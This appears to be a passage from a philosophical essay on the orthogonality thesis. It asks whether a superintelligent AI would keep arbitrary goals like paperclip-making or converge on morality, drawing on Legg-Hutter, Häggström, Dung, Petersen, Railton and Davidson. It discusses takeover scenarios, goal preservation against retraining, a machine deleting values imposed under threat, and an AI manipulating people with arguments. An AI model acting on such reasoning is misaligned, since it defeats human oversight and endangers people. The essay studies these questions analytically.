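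Much of what people call reflecting on their goals may be an attempt to work out what they already want. One reader in the thread compares a person to a walker lost in an unfamiliar region, who keeps asking whether that is the same mountain as before and whether to head towards it. The reader compares a machine with an explicit goal to someone with a map and satellite navigation, who doesn't need to ask. Another reader describes a person who thinks he wants chocolate, then reads how much fat it contains and decides he doesn't. He wanted to be thin all along, so his final goal hasn't changed. Häggström thinks people try out different purposes partly because they can't see clearly what they want, so their flexibility need not be a sign of greater intelligence.

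Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. It seems right that people keep these drives, because even a hunger striker stays hungry. But it would be odd to say that everything else people care about is only a means to food and oxygen.

Some changes don't fit the pattern easily. A woman might spend twenty years trying to get rich, nurse her dying brother, and find that she no longer cares about money. Perhaps she had wanted a good life all along and was mistaken about what it involved, but "a good life" is so vague that deciding what it means is hardly different from choosing a goal. If a superintelligence's goal were equally vague, reflection could greatly change what it pursued. So Häggström's view is more convincing for a machine with a definite goal, such as making paperclips.

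### The argument without the word

Stating the argument in other terms easily avoids the charge of equivocation. In the online thread, the authors themselves give a more formal version, in which humanity is at risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals. The dispute is then about whether the abilities a machine needs to escape control would stop it from having certain goals.

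Müller and Cannon are right that those abilities go far beyond AlphaGo's. The machine would have to understand people, money and its own power supply, and we can't conclude that such a machine could have any goal just because a narrow program can. They are also right that it could ask whether Go matters, but they don't show that the answer would make it stop playing. They call the line between asking how to win and asking whether to want to win arbitrary, but a mind that is good at answering the first question might not act on its answer to the second.

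They also don't show that reflection would improve a superintelligence's goals. One reader imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent but still prefer their own countries, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic. In reply to a similar objection, the authors say they may be assuming only that the results of reflection are not random. Another reader answers that machines might predictably come to see humans as evil for having enslaved them.

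Some readers cite AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose only goal concerns its sensory input, as proof that a very broad intelligence can have a fixed goal. Others answer that AIXI-tl never reasons about its goals, so it can't show that a mind could reflect on its goals and keep them. They are right, but a machine that was better than people at everything except questioning its own goals could still be dangerous to anyone who had to compete with it, even though it might not count as superintelligent on a strict definition.

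Müller and Cannon conclude only that they haven't found a sound version of the argument. They allow that one may exist, and that a highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Measuring intelligence by reward

Both sides of this dispute take a definition by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, as an example of the instrumental sense. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which sounds neutral about what the goals are. Legg and Hutter also turned it into a formula:

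Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes after each action and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
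- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

The reward is a number given to the agent to show it how well it is doing, like a treat for a dog. Legg and Hutter wanted a way to set goals for any agent, including one that doesn't understand language. A tester can reward the agent for winning a game, solving a puzzle or doing any other task.

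The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher by exploiting simple patterns in many other environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter consider this a minor problem, because switching languages changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But a switch that shortens one environment's description by ten bits multiplies that environment's weight by 2^10, or 1,024, which could change which of two agents scores higher. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of language as "highly nontrivial". So Chilson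 and Schwitzgebel's objection that there is no neutral way to weight different abilities also applies to the formula.

It also favors some goals over others. Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, which takes 3 bits to describe, an agent gets a reward of 1 for ringing a bell. In the second, which takes 5 bits, it gets the same reward for finding its way through a maze. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The environments' weights are 2^(−3), or 1/8, and 2^(−5), or 1/32.

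| Agent | Expected reward, bell | Expected reward, maze | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the reward | 1 | 0.8 | 1/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.150 |
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.066 |
| Counts sand and ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sand-counter counts every grain on both beaches without a mistake. It could get through the maze in moments if there were sand on the other side. It scores zero because it doesn't pursue the reward, and the formula ranks it below an agent that acts at random. Across the full set of environments, its score would be above zero, since some environments would happen to reward counting sand and others would give reward whatever it did.

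Legg and Hutter accept that the agent's goal is fixed "in a sense", but add that the environment can require almost anything in return for the reward. An agent with a different final goal could still score highly if the reward helped it achieve that goal. A sand-counter, for instance, would ring the bell if it expected this to get it a bigger beach. If the reward doesn't help, the agent scores worse the more single-mindedly it pursues its own goal. If intelligence meant Υ, the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence would be false because Υ scores every agent on reward, a reason that has nothing to do with wisdom or ethics.

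### Scoring each agent by its own goal

A natural repair would replace the reward with a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the agent achieves its own goal. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they built the reward into the environment for simplicity. With the repair, the sand-counter would score 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156, slightly more than the reward-seeker.

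However, the sand-counter may have an easier goal. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good as any other policy. A goal can be just as undemanding, since an agent that only wanted two and two to make four would score perfectly in every environment without doing anything. An agent that could set its own goal could choose an easy one, and Legg and Hutter warn that their framework would become meaningless if an agent controlled its own rewards.

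Scorers would face a further problem if they had to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal. For example, a stone's goal could assign a value of 1 to every course of events in which it does exactly what a stone does, and 0 to every other. The stone achieves this goal perfectly, so it would count as supremely intelligent. A chess program that lost every game would too, if its goal were to play exactly the moves it played.

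To exclude the stone, scorers need a stricter definition of having a goal. A reader in the thread says that people have often confused the claim that we can describe any agent as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, with the claim that the agent has such a function as a component. We can describe the stone as if it were maximising one, but nothing inside it would make it act differently if lying still stopped serving its supposed goal. A sand-counter would walk round a rock to reach more sand, but a list of its past actions isn't enough to establish that it would.

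Another repair would be to measure intelligence by how well an agent would do at many different goals if it had them. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by the word, since they would call the sand-counter clever if it could get through the maze when it wanted to. But the test works only if someone could give the agent a new goal and leave its abilities unchanged. People who doubt that any goal can go with any level of intelligence doubt that this is possible, so defenders who build it into the definition assume what they have to prove.

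The argument for danger assumes a machine that is better than people at skills such as planning, persuading and inventing, and that doesn't need goals like ours to have those skills. It doesn't require intelligence to be measurable by a single score.

### Complex minds and complex motives

Some critics think this skill depends on having a variety of goals. The software developer Maciej Cegłowski, for example, has objected that complex minds are likely to have complex motives. People, the most intelligent creatures we know of, want many things at once, while a thermostat only regulates temperature.

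Heylighen gave an evolutionary version of this objection in August 2026. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both help living things to survive. Even a bacterium changes direction when food gets scarcer or poison gets stronger. A bat's echolocation distinguishes insects to catch, obstacles to avoid and empty space, rather than giving the bat a neutral picture to compare with its preferences afterwards. A foul smell is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make you ill. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

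Heylighen also thinks that conflicting motives make a mind more capable. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers when he is less hungry that he wants to lose weight. An animal moving towards food may flee when it hears a twig crack. Each motive stops the others from going too far, and the dominant motive can change as soon as the situation does. He thinks that an AI obsessed with a single goal would be limited to a very small niche.

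The usual reply is that what is true of evolved minds need not be true of designed ones. A racehorse is fast and easily frightened, traits that both helped its ancestors escape wolves, but a motorbike is faster and has no fear. Bostrom makes this kind of reply when he argues that an artificial mind need not share the motives of social animals. The online essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes his argument and accepts it as a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but objects that people go on to treat the mere possibility of a hostile AI as a reason to think that one is likely.

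The reply is enough if intelligence and values go together only because of how animals happened to evolve. A horse, for example, doesn't need fear to run fast. Heylighen claims that intelligence needs values because a mind without them couldn't tell what was relevant. But Leela's example suggests that learned habits of attention may be enough for telling what is relevant.

Heylighen's description of AI also fits awkwardly with his conclusion. He says that AI systems have no drives of their own and take their goals from their users. If one system can serve whatever goals people bring to it, its intelligence doesn't determine what it pursues. He could answer that the values it has absorbed from human writing still limit how it pursues those goals.

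Dung discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other facts may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a machine that became highly intelligent would normally become sensitive to ethics as well, and that sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that the argument concerns what a machine can work out and leaves open what it wants. The machine might give better answers than any philosopher to questions about what it ought to do and still have no motive to act on them. The evidence from psychopaths is also about human brains, and a machine might learn quite differently.

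Even if complex minds have complex motives, those motives need not resemble ours. A machine might want paperclips, symmetrical coastlines and a certain pattern of radio noise, and balance them as carefully as people balance work and family. Its motives would be more complex than those of Bostrom's paperclip maker, but it would be no friendlier to us.

Complex motives could, however, make the machine's goals less stable. If it always gave its three aims the same relative importance, it would have a fixed standard for judging any change to itself, and a reason to protect the whole mixture. But its priorities might change with circumstances, as a dieter's do when he gets hungry. While it cared mostly about coastlines, it might rewrite itself to care less about paperclips. If it had waited an hour, it might have preferred the opposite change.

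## Whether a superior mind would see that its goals are worthless

Many people think a superintelligent paperclip maker would eventually see that paperclips aren't worth the trouble and stop making them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the usual reply, that the machine would use its intelligence to achieve its goal rather than conclude that the goal was dumb.

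The convergence argument is a careful defence of the assumption. Its conclusion is that all sufficiently intelligent minds would end up with good goals, whatever goals they started with. It has four premises and fails if any of them is false.

| Premise | Who accepts it | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone wants or believes | Moral realists | Error theorists and expressivists |
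| A superintelligence would discover them | Realists who think moral knowledge is possible | Moral sceptics |
| Knowing them would move it to act | Motivational internalists | Motivational externalists |
| That motive would outweigh its earlier goals | Plato, on one reading | Almost all philosophers today |

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but concedes that if it holds, a paperclip maker would probably abandon paperclips, and most of his argument for goal preservation would fail. He also remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tried to make things better.

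### Moral truths and how to find them

Realists often compare morality with mathematics. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who work through the same valid proof will reach the same result. If moral truths are like this, she thinks there is a "decent chance" that people and machines will come to agree about them. She doesn't claim more because what the truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

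Error theorists think moral statements are meant to describe something real, but that there is nothing there to describe. *Moral Motivation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) compares moral talk, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie saw it, to talk about unicorns. Mackie thought if anything were objectively good, everyone who knew about it would have to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. He didn't believe such properties existed, and called them "queer entities" unlike anything else in the world. This is awkward for the convergence argument, because a property that could stop any paperclip maker is the kind Mackie found incredible.

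Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. They can still hold those attitudes firmly. Häggström cites the expressivist Simon Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. But on this view, a machine that lacked that attitude wouldn't have overlooked any fact, so more intelligence would not correct it.

Realism is nevertheless the most popular view among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism, compared with 26% for anti-realism.

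The online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends the second premise by comparing moral facts with other facts that nobody can see or touch. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor. The essay argues that a mind able to discover these facts could discover moral facts too. It also warns against relying on our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker. We can just as easily imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies, but we wouldn't expect someone building a brilliant general reasoner to produce such a mind.

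However, someone can believe that only paperclips matter without contradicting himself, unlike someone who believes in a married bachelor. As one reader of the essay replied, reasoning tends to make a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets, with nothing to show which is true. A mind that started with the wrong beliefs could reason flawlessly and never reach the truth. The essayist answered that reasoning can also give us new insights. For example, someone who saw nothing wrong with indifference to pain on future Tuesdays might realize on reflection that it was irrational. Perhaps people do have such insights, but nobody can describe the ability well enough to say whether a superintelligence would need it for anything else.

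### Knowing what is right and not caring

Motivational internalism is the view that if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, then necessarily I will be motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). Everyday experience gives this view some support. A woman who decides that she ought to keep a promise rather than stop to help a stranger usually feels some pull towards keeping it. If she changes her mind about which matters more, the pull changes too. Ordinary factual beliefs don't seem to work like this, since she could believe that an antibiotic cures an infection and have no inclination to take it.

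Motivational externalists think that people who judge an act to be right are commonly, but not necessarily, motivated to do it. Their main example is the amoralist, a person who knows what is right and does not care. He may understand that he ought to repay a loan, explain why, and feel no inclination to do it. Psychopaths and people with severe depression may be real cases.

In the same 2020 survey, about 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% externalism. The convergence argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who held both views could be between about 7% and 41%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests the true share is below 41%.

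He also points out that many internalists hold only a conditional version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet the condition. But he grants the strong version for the sake of argument, because he thinks it still doesn't show that a superintelligence would be good.

Strong internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers and give wise advice while being unmoved by any of it. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Similarly, they can accept that a machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would say that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung observes "is not comforting".

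This makes it hard to defend the second and third premises together. If knowing moral truths means being able to state and apply them, a superintelligence would presumably know them but might not care about them. If it also means being moved by them, a superintelligence might never know them.

The best answer to Dung comes from philosophers who think that anyone who is unmoved has failed to understand something. Virtue theorists such as John McDowell hold that a good person's understanding of how to live gives her a fuller conception of a situation, and that this conception reliably moves her. If so, a machine that felt nothing on seeing a child in pain would lack some knowledge, and it would not surpass people in every field. But it might still predict exactly what the child would do, explain why hurting her was wrong, and sort cruel acts from kind ones without a mistake. Its ignorance would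 then show only in its lack of kindness. It would be no easier to defeat, and engineers who wanted a machine that could plan and invent would not need to correct it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Mackie found it in Plato, who thought that philosopher-kings could be trusted with unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good would overrule any contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers seem universally to reject the idea that moral motives ordinarily override others. People often know what they should do and do something else. Sekatskaya, who takes moral realism seriously, argues that recognising an obligation is different from being forced to fulfil it, and that anyone free enough to deserve praise must also be able to do wrong.

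The essay attributes human failures to weakness of will, which it expects a fully rational machine not to have. But a machine that wanted paperclips much more than it wanted to do right would not be weak-willed if it chose paperclips, because it would be acting on its stronger desire. Even a weak moral motive could still save lives. It would stop the machine from flooding a town for one extra paperclip, though perhaps not for a billion.

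### Whether acting at all commits a mind to morality

Followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant offer a different route to convergence. They argue that agents are committed to morality just by acting for reasons, so a machine would not have to discover moral facts in the world and then be moved by them. Christine Korsgaard has given the best-known recent version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

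1. When you choose a goal, you treat it as worth pursuing.
2. Most goals are not valuable in themselves. They matter because someone capable of rational choice has chosen them.
3. So by pursuing your goals, you treat the power of rational choice as the source of their value.
4. Other people have the same power, so you must treat them and their goals as mattering too.

Korsgaard, quoted in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, says that someone who makes an exception for himself acts as if a reason had "special weight and force" because it was his. By this argument, a machine that melted down a town's only bridge for steel would be inconsistent, because it would treat its own choice as a good reason for using the steel while ignoring the townspeople's choice to have a bridge.

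The paperclip maker could avoid the argument at the first step by choosing whichever plan it expected to yield the most paperclips, without considering whether paperclips were good. It could resist the second step by treating paperclips as valuable whether or not anyone had chosen them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard with the example of a coherent Caligula, a tyrant who aims to maximise the suffering in the world. This Caligula needn't make an exception for himself, since he could count his own suffering as a gain. A paperclip maker could be just as impartial and melt down its own body for paperclips when no other metal was left.

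Korsgaard's position also makes it hard to explain how anyone does wrong. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) describes Korsgaard as holding that people need the categorical imperative, Kant's basic moral principle, to make themselves agents. But a burglar who violates that principle certainly seems to be acting when he studies the alarm system and waits for the family to leave.

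Critics often complain that any account of agency modest enough for everyone to accept is too modest to yield morality. Samuel (2022) explores a more demanding account, in which being an agent involves recognizing other agents and being recognized by them. A machine that regarded people only as obstacles might then fail to be an agent, but it would still be able to take the bridge.

### A machine that has to learn its own goal

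Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for convergence from claims that he thinks Bostrom already accepts. He begins with how hard it is to say what a paperclip is. A machine told to make as many as possible would need to know whether staples count, whether a clip only 20 nanometres long counts although it could never hold paper, and whether something still counts when nobody is left to use it. Engineers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

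But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. A chess program can learn to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win. But if a machine revised its paperclip goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn better goals. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story, comes to value warmth and company over money. Perhaps he wanted happiness all along and had only a vague idea of what it was.

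Petersen's solution is for a mind to test a vague goal for coherence by making its possible meanings fit with one another and with what the mind believes. He sees this in a proposal that Bostrom discusses, in which a machine assigns probabilities to different versions of its goal and acts on the weighted average. Suppose the machine is 70% sure that a clip counts only if people can use it, and 30% sure that every clip counts. One plan would turn a town into 1,000 million clips and leave nobody to use them. Another would make 400 million clips that people will use. The first plan has an expected value of 300 million (0.3 × 1,000 million), and the second is worth 400 million on either reading, so the machine spares the town. But if the town could supply 2,000 million clips, the first plan would be worth 600 million and the machine would choose it.

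The next step concerns the boundaries between agents. A coherent plan depends on your future self carrying it out. Someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can't count on her future self to do that. Petersen, following Street, thinks she seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

Software can copy itself, merge and swap memories, so it may be unclear which later programs are the same individual. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to group such programs by their shared goals, into "teleological threads". The machine would then treat its successors as continuing its project, whether or not they were strictly the same individual.

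Petersen adds that threads also run backwards, to the designers who gave the machine its goal, so what they wanted is relevant to what that goal is. The machine could work out why people want paperclips and would settle on making useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist, it would notice that threads connect her to other people too. It would end up trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

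The backward step is the least convincing. A man may discover that his parents had him because they wanted someone to take over the farm. He can fully understand this and still become a dentist without contradicting himself. He cares what happens to his own plans after he dies because they are his, and this gives him no reason to adopt his parents' plans. A mind can also know that other creatures have goals and ignore them without being incoherent.

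Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because the argument combines many claims that are each only plausible. If six independent claims each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. He also made an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely. If engineers could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

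In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) calls the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold". He discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realise the values written in a sealed envelope. The machine would have little incentive to harm people before it knew what the envelope said, since it would probably guess that harming them violated those values. But its final goal would stay the same as its beliefs about that goal changed. The need to learn a complex goal may therefore make a machine cautious, but whether it learns a kind goal depends on what its builders have told it to look for.

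### Learning morality with everything else

A machine might also become moral through the way it acquires its intelligence. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that people learn ethics as they become intelligent. If engineers instead added ethics to a finished intelligence, someone could presumably remove it without damaging the rest. A baby learns by trying to predict what will happen next, and the most important things in her surroundings are other people. By nine months, she can work out people's goals from their behaviour. In their second year, children try to help adults who have failed at a task, even strangers, without being promised a reward. At three or four, they resist rules that seem harmful or unfair, even when someone in authority sets them.

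Railton thinks trust is essential to this learning. A baby who refused to rely on anyone without proof that they were reliable would never get the experience that could provide it. Cooperation then greatly increases what people can learn. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees are said to be about equally good at solving problems alone, but only the children will spontaneously work with others on a shared task and then share the reward. Although a manipulative person can exploit a community's knowledge, little would accumulate if everyone were manipulative.

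Railton finds further evidence in informal polls of his students. About 80% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic aversion to using physical force on someone. Railton tried a case without force, in which you beckon a man onto the track and his body stops the trolley. Between 60% and 70% still said you shouldn't. But 70% to 90% approved of waving to five workers to save them, even when a sixth responded to the wave and was killed. Most students would trust a roommate less if he had pushed or beckoned the man, but not if he had waved to the workers. They seemed to be asking what kind of person would do such a thing, which would require the same understanding of people that they use to predict behaviour.

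Greene (2017) replies to Railton that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided moral intuitions. For example, a machine that learned about people from a slave-owning society might predict slave owners very accurately and also pick up their opinions. Dung's reply to Railton applies here too, since a con artist needs to know exactly what his victim hopes for in order to rob her.

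Children also cooperate in circumstances that a superintelligence would not share. They depend on other people for years, and adults remain roughly equal in power. Railton suggests that people would be more valuable to a superintelligence as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that it should be able to see this, especially if it had grown up working with us. This is plausible while people have something to contribute. But farmers worked with horses for thousands of years and mostly stopped when they could buy tractors, and a machine that could copy itself might similarly find its copies more useful partners than any human.

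A superintelligence that really cared about people might continue to do so after it stopped needing them. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now. Goal preservation would protect kindness just as it would protect an interest in paperclips. Sekatskaya thinks a machine would keep its moral values only if it identified with them. If it had learned to behave well only under threat of retraining, it would look for a way to delete those values.

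### Education and better goals

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues from human history that intelligence and goals are connected. He rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis because anyone who accepts it, he writes, can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment", as he does. He thinks education has helped to end slavery and emancipate women by improving what people want, as well as their ability to get it. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mostly about heroin. But he thinks separating intelligence from good goals normally takes some effort, and he accepts only what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

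He treats the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted better thinkers, while the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly mediocre, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. But the war was far from a clean test, because many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled the Nazis' persecution of Jews and didn't need any special moral insight to choose a side. The winning alliance also included Stalin's Soviet Union.

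A reader who replied to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* said it had never occurred to him that academics believed college made students more ethical, and suggested testing the idea. But even if education does improve people, Aaronson's conclusion doesn't follow. A former slave's memoir can change a reader's politics by showing him how much slaves suffered, because he already cares about suffering. A paperclip maker could read the same memoir and learn only how people behave in captivity. Aaronson himself says that, if the thesis were true, education would still be good for anyone who shared your values. Perhaps people share enough sympathies for education to improve most of them.

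The essay makes a similar argument from evolution, which shaped people to have children but also gave them the ability to reason, and so to question their instincts. It suggests that a paperclip maker that experienced pleasure would realise that pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips. But the people who overcame some of their instincts had others to draw on, including sympathy and a sense of fairness. A mind that wanted only paperclips would have no other desire to weigh against that one. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

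Aaronson also doubts that powerful machines would pursue only one goal. He is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that if one of their goals were the pursuit and application of wisdom, they wouldn't kill people to make paperclips. That seems much more likely than a pure paperclip maker reforming itself, but only because the machine would have started with a good goal.

### When the moral truth is unwelcome

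People would be safe with a perfectly moral superintelligence only if morality required it to spare them. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. If that theory were true, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would turn us into hedonium too.

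Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but people keep the Milky Way. About a hundred billion galaxies would remain for pleasure, so sparing ours would reduce the total by roughly a hundred-billionth. A machine that cared only about maximising pleasure would still refuse, for the same reason that a paperclip maker would flood a valley for one extra paperclip.

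A superintelligence might also discover values that people have never considered. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* speculates that machines trying to understand why the universe exists might find a cosmic purpose, and that knowing it might change what any rational agent wants. That purpose might not include people. The article argues that machines can reliably help us only if they understand first-hand what it is like to have goals and relationships. They would have to be rational agents to understand this, and as rational agents they might discover that people don't matter.

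Even a moral truth that required kindness to people could be inconvenient for the machine's owners. Sekatskaya argues that a machine would have a duty to disobey instructions it discovered to be in conflict with morality. One likely source of conflict is an order that the machine regard itself as a mere tool.

Bostrom has considered telling a superintelligence to do whatever is morally right, on the grounds that it could understand morality better than we do. This would make the third and fourth premises unnecessary, because the builders would supply the motive. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes a passage in which he adds that, if there are probably no suitable moral truths, the machine could instead shut itself down or do what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But if there were such truths and they demanded hedonium, the machine would not fall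 back on human wishes.

The convergence argument could still give us reason to worry less. Suppose someone gives Häggström's tall order a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is false. The overall risk is then 10%, plus half the probability that the true morality would lead the machine to get rid of us. Häggström also describes a middle possibility, suggested by Armstrong, in which reflection leads minds to one of several final goals, depending on where they start. Engineers would then have to work out which of those goals people could live with, and start the machine close enough to one of them.

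Dung suggests that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but many people would take this conclusion as evidence that the moral theory behind it was false. They would also have to decide whether to believe a superintelligence that said morality required our extinction. It might have discovered a moral truth or made a mistake, or it might want our iron to make paperclips and have chosen the argument most likely to stop us from resisting.

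## Whether we could recognise such a mind from its behaviour

People usually judge that a creature is clever by watching it get something they know it wants. A crow that bends a wire into a hook to pull meat from a tube looks clever. An observer who didn't know that crows eat meat would see a bird damaging a piece of wire. Similarly, the Legg–Hutter formula gave the sand-counter a score of zero because it measured success at something the sand-counter wasn't trying to do.

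People could misjudge a superintelligence with an alien goal in the same way. Suppose it spent a century moving boulders a few centimetres at a time. People who saw the machinery might think the superintelligence was stupid, and those who saw only the boulders might think a glacier had moved them. They would need to know the purpose of the work to see that it was clever, but they probably wouldn't look for a purpose unless they already suspected that a mind was responsible.

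### Davidson's principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson found a similar circle in language. You can't tell what a stranger's sentences mean without knowing a good deal about what he believes, and you can't find out what he believes in any detail until you understand his sentences. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, proposes starting with which sentences he accepts as true, because you can detect that without understanding him.

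Suppose someone accepts the sentence "Plim" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry. We would naturally guess that "Plim" means "It's raining", but that assumes they can usually tell whether it is raining. If they were just as likely to believe it was raining on a dry day, "Plim" could mean anything.

The principle of charity requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker is right about most things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, which means treating the speaker's beliefs as mostly consistent with one another, and correspondence, which means treating them as mostly true of the world around him. Davidson thinks interpreters follow the principle out of necessity rather than kindness, because they couldn't begin to interpret anyone without it.

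Charity still allows for mistakes. Davidson imagines that you and a friend are watching a ketch, a sailing boat with two masts, and your friend calls it a handsome yawl. A yawl is similar but has its smaller mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can weigh these explanations only because you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat and that it has masts.

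Davidson concludes that we can't make sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours. He first considers a quick argument for this: any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. He thinks this is true but unsatisfactory as it stands, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

So Davidson looks for another test of whether an activity is speech. One candidate is that most of what the speakers accept is true, even if we can't translate any of it. Davidson answers that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to match each sentence with a statement, in our own language, of when it is true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. We have to translate the German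 to write the second half of that statement.

He also imagines that someone can translate Saturnian into English and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This doesn't show that a language could be too many steps away from ours for us to translate, because we would have only the Saturnian's word that he was translating anything, and we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly.

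This argument gives us reason to doubt that a speaker could be foreign to us in every respect, but not that one could have alien goals. In this paper, Davidson requires agreement about beliefs. A paperclip maker that told us there was steel in the bridge and that the tide was coming in would be easy to interpret, because it would be right about both. We could also work out what it meant by "paperclip" without sharing its interest in paperclips. Davidson mentions that a fuller theory would consider what speakers wish were true as well as what they accept, but he doesn't claim there that their wishes must resemble ours.

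### Williamson's Martians

In 1987 the philosopher Timothy Williamson challenged Davidson with a thought experiment about superintelligent Martians, which *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) describes and tries to answer. Williamson thinks cats can probably have some simple thoughts, but their brains will never allow them to think about complex numbers. He argues that humans are the cleverest creatures around only by accident, so creatures could evolve whose thoughts are as far beyond us as ours are beyond cats. His Martians speak fluent English, and they tell us that only the duller parts of their language have English equivalents.

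Williamson argues that if such Martians are possible, Davidson has two options. He can say that truth extends only as far as human abilities, which makes truth depend on us, or that humans are potentially able to know everything. Mantykoski chooses the second option and thinks it is harmless, because something can be possible in principle even if we are probably not clever enough to do it.

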